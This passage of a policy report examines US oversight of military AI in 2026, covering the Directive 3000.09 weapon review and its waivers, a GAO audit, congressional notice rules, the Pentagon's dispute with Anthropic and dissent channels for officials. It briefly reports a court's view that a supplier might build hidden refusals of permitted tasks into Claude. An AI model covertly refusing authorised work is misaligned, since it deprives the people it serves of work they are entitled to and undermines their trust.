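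Each of these officials has a veto, because the weapon can't proceed without all three approvals. In the earlier example, each reviewer approved 90 per cent of safe systems and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. Six such reviewers, judging independently, would all approve an unsafe weapon only about seven times in 10,000, but would also block nearly half of the safe ones. The real review has fewer independent opinions, because two of the officials sign at both stages and all four get advice from the same working group. One misleading test report could therefore persuade all four.

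Officials may also disagree even when they accept the same report. The directive calls for them to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It sets no numerical limit, so a policy official worried about allies and a general worried about losing a battle could reasonably choose different limits.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule is useful for AI because a software update can change how a weapon behaves without changing anything an inspector could see. However, the armed service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. If the service asks, the working group advises on whether the weapon needs a review, but a service that wrongly believes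 an update is minor may never ask.

### What the review leaves out

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts automatic defences that protect bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that a human supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. Supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles are exempt too, as are some non-lethal weapons.

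The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Breaking Defense reported that the supervisor of a defensive system no longer has to be in the same place as the weapon. If the network fails, the weapon may still fire with nobody on site supervising it. That could save lives if an enemy jams communications before a missile attack, or kill people if the system malfunctions, as Patriot air defences did in 2003. The revision also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, observed that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. Limiting targets to equipment also protects people less than it seems to, because enemy tanks usually have crews inside.

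The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or systems that aren't weapons. Maven would not need the senior review as long as a person chooses each target. Even software that finds targets, ranks them and suggests when to fire counts as semi-autonomous if an operator makes the choice. The directive barely addresses how long the operator has to check the software's suggestion.

Laboratory work and field experiments don't need approval either. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible policy office in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not cover them. This exemption makes sense for an ordinary weapon, because an experiment at a test range threatens few people. But if an AI model could be dangerous during training, the review would start too late. There would be no review at all if nobody planned to put the model in a weapon.

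The largest gap is that any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. One request and one signature can then replace all six approvals. A waiver doesn't remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, but those depend on testers and military lawyers who can say no, and Hegseth dismissed some of the most senior military lawyers in 2025.

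### A check with no public record

In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review. The policy was then more than six years old. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or any such weapon had received a waiver.

Little more has become public since then. When campaigners against autonomous weapons asked about the review's history in January 2023, the Pentagon said it couldn't comment on specific weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody outside government can therefore say how many weapons the reviewers have approved, changed or refused.

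Even an unused review might have made weapons safer, if engineers kept a human in control partly to avoid it. But they may have done so because the technology wasn't ready, or the weapons may have stayed in the experimental stage, where no review applies. The public record would look the same in each case, so the 2019 statement is weak evidence about whether the review had an effect.

Some supporters of the 2023 revision saw it mainly as help for people building such weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said the old version didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask. The revision added a flowchart and the working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". A clearer procedure makes approval easier, but it also makes it harder to claim later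 that nobody knew a review was necessary.

### The orders of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. The strategy also called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

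The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board to clear obstacles to adopting AI, and the board can waive requirements that don't come from law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, but it reserves waivers for the deputy secretary, so the board may have no power over the senior review. Testing and certification rules with no basis in law look much more likely to be waived, so a weapon could still go through senior review without some of the tests that the reviewers rely on.

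President Trump went further on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. It requires Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It also gives officials 120 days to revise their buying procedures to bring in the most advanced models from several companies quickly.

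The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to report and explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, worried about a rushed revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that after an accident in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases there or the right to fly over it. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego's argument is effective because he accepts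 the goal of military strength and questions whether faster approval would serve it.

In August 2025 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, also made the department's central AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the office's predecessor, said the move signalled to the military that AI wasn't a priority. Supporters replied that combining research and deployment would deliver AI faster.

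Both sides were arguing about adoption, but the move also affects how independent the reviewers' advice is. The AI office and the research under secretary each send a representative to the working group that advises the senior reviewers. Both representatives now answer to the same boss, whose job includes getting new technology built, so their joint endorsement of a weapon is less reassuring than before.

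The side that delivers weapons also has new posts. In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for all unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He has since announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. Under the 2023 directive, neither would have a vote in the senior review, and commanders must get approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires that review. This approval requirement is one of the provisions to look for in any new version of the directive.

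### What Congress gets to know

The U.S. Congress has mostly responded by requiring information. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. An earlier law requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

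The notice can expose a waiver but can't delay it. Officials counted Maven's strikes in Iran over 38 days. In a campaign of that length, officials could lawfully wait until about a week before the end to notify Congress of a waiver issued on the first day. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the law doesn't require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They suggest requiring one, as well as regular updates on waivers with no end date.

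The wording may also leave a loophole, because the reporting duty covers waivers "under" the directive. If the Barrier Removal Board waived some other testing rule for an autonomous weapon, the department could argue that it had nothing to report. Congress could close this gap by asking for notice of any waived safety test, whichever rule required it.

The number of reports is another problem. According to Fortune (2026), the law required the Pentagon to produce about 500 reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, and the department now uses AI to help write them. A short notice about one weapon is probably easier to use than a long annual report, but someone in Congress still has to recognise that it matters.

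The same defence act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including AGI. Its tasks include developing a policy for evaluating and governing such systems and a strategy for keeping humans in charge of decisions. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are to lead it. They are useful choices because the deputy secretary can already waive the review of an autonomous weapon, and the vice chairman can refuse to approve such a weapon.

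However, the law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to set it up by 1 April 2026 and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Even if the committee started on time, it could meet the legal minimum with three or four meetings before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee by 30 June, though the law doesn't require an announcement. They warn that its busy members may delegate the work to people with less power, who would write the report and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

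Congress also told the Pentagon to create a team that will write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, and the team has until January 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. Maven easily qualifies, but a far more capable model that 50 people use for secret planning would not. The number of users is a poor guide to the harm a powerful model might do, although it is a sensible guide to how many people a faulty office tool will inconvenience.

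Lawmakers may write some of the rules into law. The House's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack by an autonomous system. The Senate's draft is more detailed and sets minimum standards, but as of July it didn't directly mention the waiver. A defence secretary would find a legal minimum harder to rewrite than a directive, but any mistakes in it would also be harder to fix, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that it could expire after a year or two unless Congress renews it.

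### The October 2026 audit

GAO's audit of 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI rules. It covered Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The central AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and agencies are supposed to carry it out.

A 2022 plan divided this work into 64 lines of effort, 29 of which were still incomplete in April 2026. The central office had permission to fill ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, but only three people were in place in February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire more while the office was being reorganised. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by then and thought the true number was probably higher. Three people couldn't examine them all closely, and even ten would struggle, so most of the checking has to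 happen inside the services.

A council was meant to help the services do that, but it didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit, four parts of the department had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out what others had done while it was setting up its own oversight. The council has started meeting again, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

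People were busy, and no rule required the council to meet again. Nobody seems to have abolished it or objected to it. A safety body can stop working this way without a dispute that outsiders would notice, which is a reason to write a meeting schedule into its charter, as GAO recommended.

Between June and August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main armed services, about one AI system each. Three of the projects included weapons, with AI for seeing through camouflage and recognising targets, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

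| Question about the chosen system | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |
| Does your guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | 9 yes |
| Does your guidance set up oversight activities, or begin to? | 7 yes |

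EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of these figures and GAO's warning that they don't represent the whole department. With only ten systems, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, even if GAO had chosen the systems at random. The offices also answered for themselves and had some reason to appear careful.

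The survey's worst answers are still informative. Two more offices had created an oversight body than had given one something to do, which is the harder step. The four offices that hadn't identified any operational risks may have had harmless systems, or they may not have looked. The three that didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because senior reviewers are supposed to see a monitoring plan before they approve an autonomous weapon. Not all the systems GAO asked about needed that review, but the same services would have to write the plan for any weapon that did.

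An official who wants to refuse a system for safety reasons needs evidence, but secrecy and contractors' proprietary technology may make it impossible to get. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools weren't available on its classified networks. The Air Force said it couldn't learn enough about the data or algorithms in companies' proprietary models.

In an email, the Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but GAO lists both as open. The department's record suggests it may not act quickly. The DoD Office of Inspector General had already found the AI office's responsibilities unclear because key policies were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after the deputy secretary ordered work on them.

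### Testers, civilian harm and the Minab school

The Pentagon's independent testing office, known as DOT&E, evaluates weapons under realistic conditions, and the directive gives it a large role in autonomous weapons. The office approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were rigorous enough. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The department said it was removing duplication and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some overlap is likely because the services run their own tests, but they also want the weapons they are testing. The cut came before the proposed 240-fold increase in the budget of DAWG, the Pentagon's drone group. That increase would produce many more designs to test.

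In 2025 the department also began dismantling the offices that helped commanders prevent and investigate civilian deaths. In his letter, Gallego asked whether DAWG had any staff of its own for this work. Such staff don't usually have a veto, but they know where the schools and hospitals are and what has gone wrong before, so their role is more like that of the testers than that of the senior reviewers.

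A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab shows why that knowledge matters. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign, a missile hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had apparently relied on outdated intelligence in which the school was still part of a neighbouring military base, as the building had once been.

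Old data and a failure to check it would be enough to explain the strike. Many people suspected AI because the military was using Maven in the campaign, but the preliminary finding neither establishes that AI selected the school nor rules out that an AI system handled the data at some point. Until the military publishes the full chain of decisions, it would be wrong to cite Minab as a proven AI failure or as proof that AI played no part.

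The senior review probably wouldn't have helped, since it doesn't apply when people choose the target. To catch the mistake, someone had to compare the old record with recent images and notice the school. AI might have done that well if asked to look for changes, but if it had worked from the same outdated record, it could have passed on the mistake more quickly.

### Is delay more dangerous?

The Pentagon's case for speed is strongest where people are already under attack. Cheap drones threaten American bases, and their makers can change them in weeks. A spokesperson said the military's counter-drone task force will not tolerate "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat changes so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of recent guidance meant to reform the long approval process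 for buying and fielding these defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The Pentagon is in effect arguing that wrongly rejecting a system, or even approving it late, does more harm than critics admit. That can be true. Suppose a new counter-drone weapon would save four lives a month, and a two-month test would lower the chance of an accident that kills 20 people from 30 to 10 per cent. Eight people would die because of the delay, and the test would save four lives on average, so fielding the weapon immediately would be better. If the accident would kill 100 people, the test would save 20 lives on average and be well worth the delay.

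The numbers are invented, but they show why speed can't always matter more. Whether it does depends on how much the test would reveal, how bad the accident would be and how much harm the delay would do. The January strategy puts speed first before anyone has estimated these for a particular weapon. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 suits the problem better, because an official has to claim that a specific need is urgent.

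People who favour testing reply that it speeds adoption. The Pentagon made this argument in 2022, when it said that trustworthy AI would overcome soldiers' hesitation, and GAO repeats it in the audit. A pilot would plausibly switch off a system that has made a dangerous mistake, and one bad accident could ground a whole fleet. But Maven's users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, while most of the Responsible AI posts were probably still empty. Soldiers in a war may use whatever is available, or whatever their commanders tell them to use. Better safety work would probably help adoption most after a visible failure, but it would be better to start that work before one.

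A more useful reply is that the military can test faster. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported that in December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops could get weapons sooner. If testers join a project at the beginning, they can find faults while they are still cheap to fix, leaving fewer to find in the final review. This requires more testers early on, which is hard to reconcile with cutting the office that sets the standards.

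### The British approach

Britain has no direct equivalent of the American senior review. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published more detailed rules, JSP 936, which require each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI.

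The British rules apply to military AI in general, including software that only advises people, so they would cover a British version of Maven even if a human chose every target. That is an advantage over a review that concentrates on autonomous weapons. But the responsible officer works inside the organisation that wants the system, much like the welfare official who owns the fraud model at the Department for Work and Pensions. The three American reviewers are further from the project, at least until someone requests a waiver.

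Britain must also check whether new weapons are lawful, because it has ratified a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires such checks. The United States has not ratified that treaty and carries out its legal reviews under its own policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite. British ministers can't remove their duty by changing a policy, but they have a good deal of freedom in how they carry it out, since the treaty doesn't say who must do the review or require the government to publish it.

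## What followed when US agencies disagreed over Anthropic's models in 2026?

In July 2026 the Air Force was telling contractors to remove every Anthropic product, while the NSA, which belongs to the same department, reportedly went on using one of the company's models to look for weaknesses in computer networks. The dispute had begun over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The split among officials did little to restrain either, and mostly left different offices following different rules.

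### Any lawful use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon accepted the terms for about two years, gave the company a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

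That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses", and its January 2026 strategy made similar wording compulsory for AI suppliers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

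Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon and asked Anthropic to trust the department. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander would understandably reject that in a war. The Pentagon's case also has a democratic basis, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. But a company may decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

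Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic called these threats "inherently contradictory", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). They would have had opposite effects, since the first would have removed Claude from military systems and the second would have kept it there. But "inherently contradictory" is slightly too strong, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

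### The supply-chain label

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced, in a decision he called final, that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

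Hegseth announced the designation before the paperwork for it was complete, so even a perfect risk assessment could hardly have worked as a check. Michael's four-page memo on the risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before such a designation, but the recommendation to Hegseth cited an analysis from the chief information officer. The law also allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the Pentagon's records did not show which ones it had considered. The Pentagon later conceded procedural errors.

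Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." His willingness to sign a contract is hard to explain, because the government later told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance whatever the contract said. Perhaps he thought at the time that an agreement would remove the danger.

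Most of the civilian agencies in the lawsuit complied with Trump's order within days. The personnel office blocked Claude, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use, and State Department staff got instructions to cancel everything "ASAP". A few agencies did nothing or took only temporary steps. Open objections came largely from people who had left government. Michael Hayden, the former head of the CIA and NSA, and retired military leaders wrote that the supply chain risk label was meant for companies beholden to foreign adversaries, according to an NPR report carried in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

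### The Air Force's order and its reversal

The Pentagon repeatedly changed its deadline for removing Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense obtained several of the memos and traced most of the changes in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date of order | Issued by | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth, on social media | 27 August |
| 6 March | Pentagon chief information officer | 2 September |
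| 2 April | Pentagon chief information officer | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, for its contractors | 1 September |
| By mid-August | Notice to the same contractors | Suspended "for now" |

The April memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A week earlier, a federal judge had temporarily blocked that designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, which probably explains the new wording. The Pentagon's technology chief had meanwhile insisted that the ban still applied, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*.

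The July order told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them a month later. This was harder than deleting a program, because companies build software on one another's products and may not know which of them rely on Claude. The only detailed account of the reversal is *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted in August. It appears to be a New York Times report, as it contains that paper's disclosure about suing OpenAI. According to the report, contractors learned within a month of the order that they could disregard it for the time being. Any contractor that had obeyed promptly had therefore spent money on work the Air Force no longer required. Contractors will probably remember that it was better to wait the next time the Pentagon orders an urgent removal, even if the danger is more obvious.

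### The NSA's case for Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April and offered it to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The NSA had begun deploying it by about mid-April, according to news reports cited in the California ruling.

Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. Current and former officials also said the agency was testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said giving up the model would amount to "unilateral disarmament". All these claims come from the apparent New York Times report, which did not name the officials. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported a similar general position from the agency's deputy director, but that article doesn't confirm the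 details about Mythos.

The defensive argument is strong. If a rival will soon have a model that finds the same flaws, the Pentagon has limited time to fix them, and American experts quoted in the August report thought China was perhaps six months behind or less. The argument for breaking into foreign networks is different, because doing so adds a dangerous use instead of preventing one. The former official's word "disarmament" suggests that they had this second purpose at least partly in mind.

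An unnamed Pentagon official replied that the military still had immediate access to the world's most advanced AI, giving the example of a version of Google's Gemini that it had integrated within four days of commercial release. The reply addresses the complaint that the Pentagon is slow, but not the NSA's claim about Mythos. A fair test would give both models the same military software and count the serious flaws each one found, but no such comparison is public.

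The August report described the NSA's argument alongside the Air Force's decision to back down but did not establish that one caused the other. Anthropic's lawsuits are another possible explanation, because Breaking Defense had pointed out in July that a judge could force agencies and contractors to undo the removals. It is also unclear how the NSA kept its access. The March removal memo mentioned a "risk mitigation plan for approval", according to TheNews' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a repost of a CBS News story. This suggests that offices could apply for exemptions, but there is no public record that the NSA did.

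### Waiting for the White House

Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. News reports around that time said the White House budget office was preparing a procedure for agencies to use the model. Later that month, Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up", according to Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*.

Agencies still lacked clear directions on 10 June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders didn't know how to obtain Mythos and use it on their networks. The judge had suspended Trump's ban more than two months earlier, and NSPM-11 had just directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster. An official who wanted to use Mythos could cite the court's order,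 but might reasonably have wondered whether the president still objected.

The White House then made rules for particular problems as they arose. It briefly cut off access to Mythos for foreigners, including some who had helped to invent it. In early August it told leading AI companies that the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons. The reviews exempt open models, which users can modify themselves. An anonymous executive who had been briefed said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

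The NSA has a leading role in the new voluntary testing programme, which is sensible because few other agencies know as much about breaking into networks. But if the reports about Mythos are right, the NSA also wants to use the models it tests, and it finds the same skills useful that make them dangerous. Another agency should probably have access to the NSA's test results.

Senior officials were still contradicting one another in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on the 2nd, "We trust Anthropic." The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

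### Two court rulings

Both officials could find some support in the courts, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws and the company had to challenge each designation separately.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government. The Pentagon had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once it is deployed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

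On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on the second designation, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In April the same three judges had declined to suspend this designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

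On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have decided it by early December. For now, the Pentagon is allowed to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but not to stop them from using it for their civilian customers. It is not publicly clear what the Pentagon has told the contractors whose deadline it suspended in August.

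### Risk or authority?

Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic was mostly about authority. He accepted that the company's worries were understandable, but better evidence of Claude's mistakes would not have persuaded him to let a supplier limit lawful uses of the model. Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was about risk, so a more reliable model could in principle resolve that objection. His objection to surveillance was partly about authority. He thought the law was out of date, and the Pentagon could fairly ask why a company should fill the gap instead of Congress.

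Michael's memo presented Anthropic's demands as a risk in themselves, stating that the danger rose when the company insisted on its terms and again when it argued in the press. Katsas gave the most plausible version of this argument, which is that a supplier with strong views about how customers should use its model has a motive to build in hidden refusals that the Pentagon's tests might miss. But a supplier that kept the same views private would only look safer. Treating open disagreement as evidence of likely sabotage therefore gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their models' faults. A group of 38 people working in AI made a similar point to the California court, warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate.

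The NSA and the Pentagon's leadership had a more ordinary disagreement about risk. Michael worried about the harm from approving an untrustworthy model, while the NSA worried about the loss from rejecting a useful one. Tests could narrow that disagreement. They would narrow the one between Lutnick and Michael much less, because Lutnick's reason for trusting Anthropic was "They've done what we asked."

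Dependence on one supplier is a separate and real problem. According to Scientific American, the hardest part of removing Claude would be rebuilding what engineers had built around it. Anthropic can't switch off a model the Pentagon already has, but it could refuse to supply the next one, and an old model loses its value quickly. The remedy is to have several suppliers. By about the start of May, the Pentagon had agreements with other leading AI companies, which it could have signed without calling Anthropic a security threat.

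### The effect on how agencies used AI

The dispute restrained some use, but not where the danger was greatest. The housing finance regulator and the Treasury quickly stopped using Claude, while the NSA reportedly kept testing Mythos for breaking into foreign networks. Autonomous weapons were not an immediate use of Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot and had not connected it to weapon commands.

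No serving official appears to have argued publicly for keeping Anthropic's two limits. The officials who defended the company wanted to use its models, while their opponents preferred another supplier's. The requirement to accept any lawful use stayed in place throughout the dispute. If the NSA's side had won completely, the government would have used more AI, with no new limit on weapons or surveillance.

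The agencies were inconsistent, but if the NSA's claims about Mythos are right, a ban that every office obeyed would have left weaknesses in military networks for longer. Exceptions often make sense when one office needs a model much more than another, but it is hard for others to examine an exception that nobody has to explain. Congress now requires notice when the Pentagon waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, and it could ask for similar notice when an office keeps using a model that the department has banned. The notice could be classified, as long as it gave the reason for the exception and named the official who approved it.

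Congress could also decide part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene. On domestic surveillance, where Amodei thought existing law was weakest, the draft is less specific than several rival proposals.

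## What happens to officials who object, and is their resistance legitimate?

Former officials could criticise the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic without risking a government career, but serving officials who object can lose a promotion, a security clearance or their job. Some agencies have official routes for dissent, and Congress has passed laws to protect people who report wrongdoing, but both protect less than they seem to. Since 2025 the Trump administration has removed many of the watchdogs who investigate reprisals, and the Supreme Court has strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials.

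### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two choices for people who think their organisation is going wrong. They can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyal officials put off leaving and may argue harder for change, but they may also wait in silence and hope that things improve.

The option to resign can strengthen or weaken internal dissent. Leaders listen more carefully to people who might resign, as the surveillance dispute of 2004 suggests. But if leaving is easy, those who care most about the problem tend to go first, and the people who remain complain less. An agency that loses its best AI testers to private companies may therefore hear fewer objections even though the problems remain.

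Hirschman also discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. They could tell themselves that the policy would be worse without them, and this excuse became more persuasive as the policy became more dangerous. The White House could also treat a known doubter as its official dissenter, whose predictable objections it did not have to answer. George Ball, a senior diplomat, played this part. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, call his opposition to the war the department's "worst-kept secret". He left in 1966, and the number of American troops in Vietnam kept rising.

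Resigning publicly doesn't reliably work either. The diplomat Brady Kiesling resigned in protest at the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel*, but the invasion went ahead. An official who resigns also loses any say in later decisions.

### Two official routes

In 1970 more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and somebody leaked it. President Nixon called a senior State Department official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire the signers. The department did not fire them, and over the next two years it created the Dissent Channel, partly to keep future objections internal.

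The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, set up its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The State Department and the NRC handle objections differently. The State Department steps below come from an older edition of its rules, *Dissent Channel* (1998), and the NRC steps come from *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023).

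| Step | State Department | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Employees who are US citizens, but not contractors | Employees and contractors |
| To what | Foreign policy | An established technical, legal or policy position |
| First response | Policy planning staff acknowledge the message within two working days and send copies to the secretary of state and other leaders | A programme manager screens it, with a goal of ten business days, and may try to settle it informally |
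| Review | No separate review | A panel, normally of three people, investigates and writes a report |
| Answer | A substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days | A senior manager decides and gives reasons, with a goal of 135 business days |
| Appeal | None | Employees can appeal to the agency's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners; the goal is 77 business days |

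The State Department's dissent channel mainly ensures that leaders hear objections. Officials can send a message without approval, and a supervisor who receives one must forward it promptly. But leaders only have to reply. *Stifling Dissent*, a study of dissent channels up to 2020 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that several former diplomats said recent replies might simply repeat existing policy.

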